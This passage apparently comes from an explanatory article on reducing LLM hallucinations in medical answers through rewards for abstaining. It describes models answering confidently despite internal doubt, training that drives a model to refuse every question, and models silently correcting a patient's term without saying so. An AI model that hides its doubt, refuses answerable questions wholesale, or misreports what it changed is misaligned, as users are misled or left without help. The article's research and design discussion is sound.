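A benchmark that reports only the total would show an improvement, even though a patient who asks about one of the fake drugs now has a 75% chance of getting an invented answer, up from 50%.

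The same distinction may explain why Mo and colleagues, who prompted models to reason, and Jung and Gonen, who tested models trained to reason, got opposite results with made-up terms. But the evidence is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, a reasoning model, hallucinated less than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, although the experiment's scoring gives little information about abstention.

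Doubt often appears in a model's reasoning but not in its answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty when they assessed the written reasoning as well as the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 paper on reasoning models, likewise found that these models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. This may be why a system prompt can help, since it only has to make existing doubt more likely to appear in the answer.

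### Rewarding "I don't know"

If rewarding only correct answers discourages abstention, developers can add a reward for admitting ignorance. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns r. A model with probability p of being right earns more by answering when

p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r) / 2

When r is −0.5, the model does better by answering whenever it is more than 25% likely to be right, which is the accuracy of random guessing among four options. When r is 0.3, it should answer only if it is more than 65% likely to be right.

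*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different rewards on MedMCQA, which contains multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. With the reward at 0.3, Qwen 3 4B declined 41.0% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. It answered the remaining 48.7% correctly, compared with at most 67.5% before, so it may have lost nearly 19 percentage points of correct answers while removing 22 points of wrong ones. This may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but not for questions where a wrong answer would be harmless.

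Granite 3.3 2B, a smaller model, was more sensitive to the reward for declining. With the reward at −0.5, it never declined and got 49.1% right. At 0.3, it declined every question. This may be because the model couldn't tell which questions it would get right. If so, its chance of being right was about 49% on every question, below the 65% needed for answering to earn more than declining. Rewarding abstention helps only if the model has some internal signal of which questions it can answer.

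The way training compares answers can also push a model towards constant refusal. In a common method, the model answers the same question several times, and the program reinforces answers that score above the group's average. Suppose six of eight answers are wrong and score −1 each, while two are "I don't know" and score 0. The average is −0.75, so both refusals are reinforced. *KARL* (2026) reports that such groups dominate learning about abstention. If all eight answers become refusals, they score the same and the model learns nothing more from that question, even if it could eventually have found the answer.

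KARL's remedy is to train in two stages. The model first tries to answer as much as it can, which reveals the limits of its knowledge, and only then learns where to abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes another approach, for models that search the web. It bases the reward for refusing on how often the model succeeds at each question:

reward for refusing = (1 − adjusted success rate) − penalty

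If the adjusted success rate is 70%, refusing earns 0.3 before the penalty, and the model earns more by answering. If the rate is 10%, refusing earns 0.9. The adjustment keeps very low success rates from making the reward for refusing hard questions too high, and the penalty changes during training to keep the model from refusing everything.

Hallucinations are harder to reduce on open-ended questions, which are what patients ask. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, training by reward alone failed to reduce them because the original model wrote "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it. Developers can train the model on examples of declining to answer before using rewards. *TIAR* (2026) reviews earlier methods of this kind. Some use questions with "I don't know" as the target answer, and others present several answers and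 teach the model to prefer the refusal.

Rewarding a model only according to whether it answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines to answer gives it no credit for saying that it corrected a term. If a patient misspells atorvastatin and the model answers correctly about atorvastatin, it earns the full point whether or not it mentions the change. To reduce silent corrections, developers would have to score disclosure separately, for example by giving a correct answer a full point if it states the change and half a point if it doesn't.
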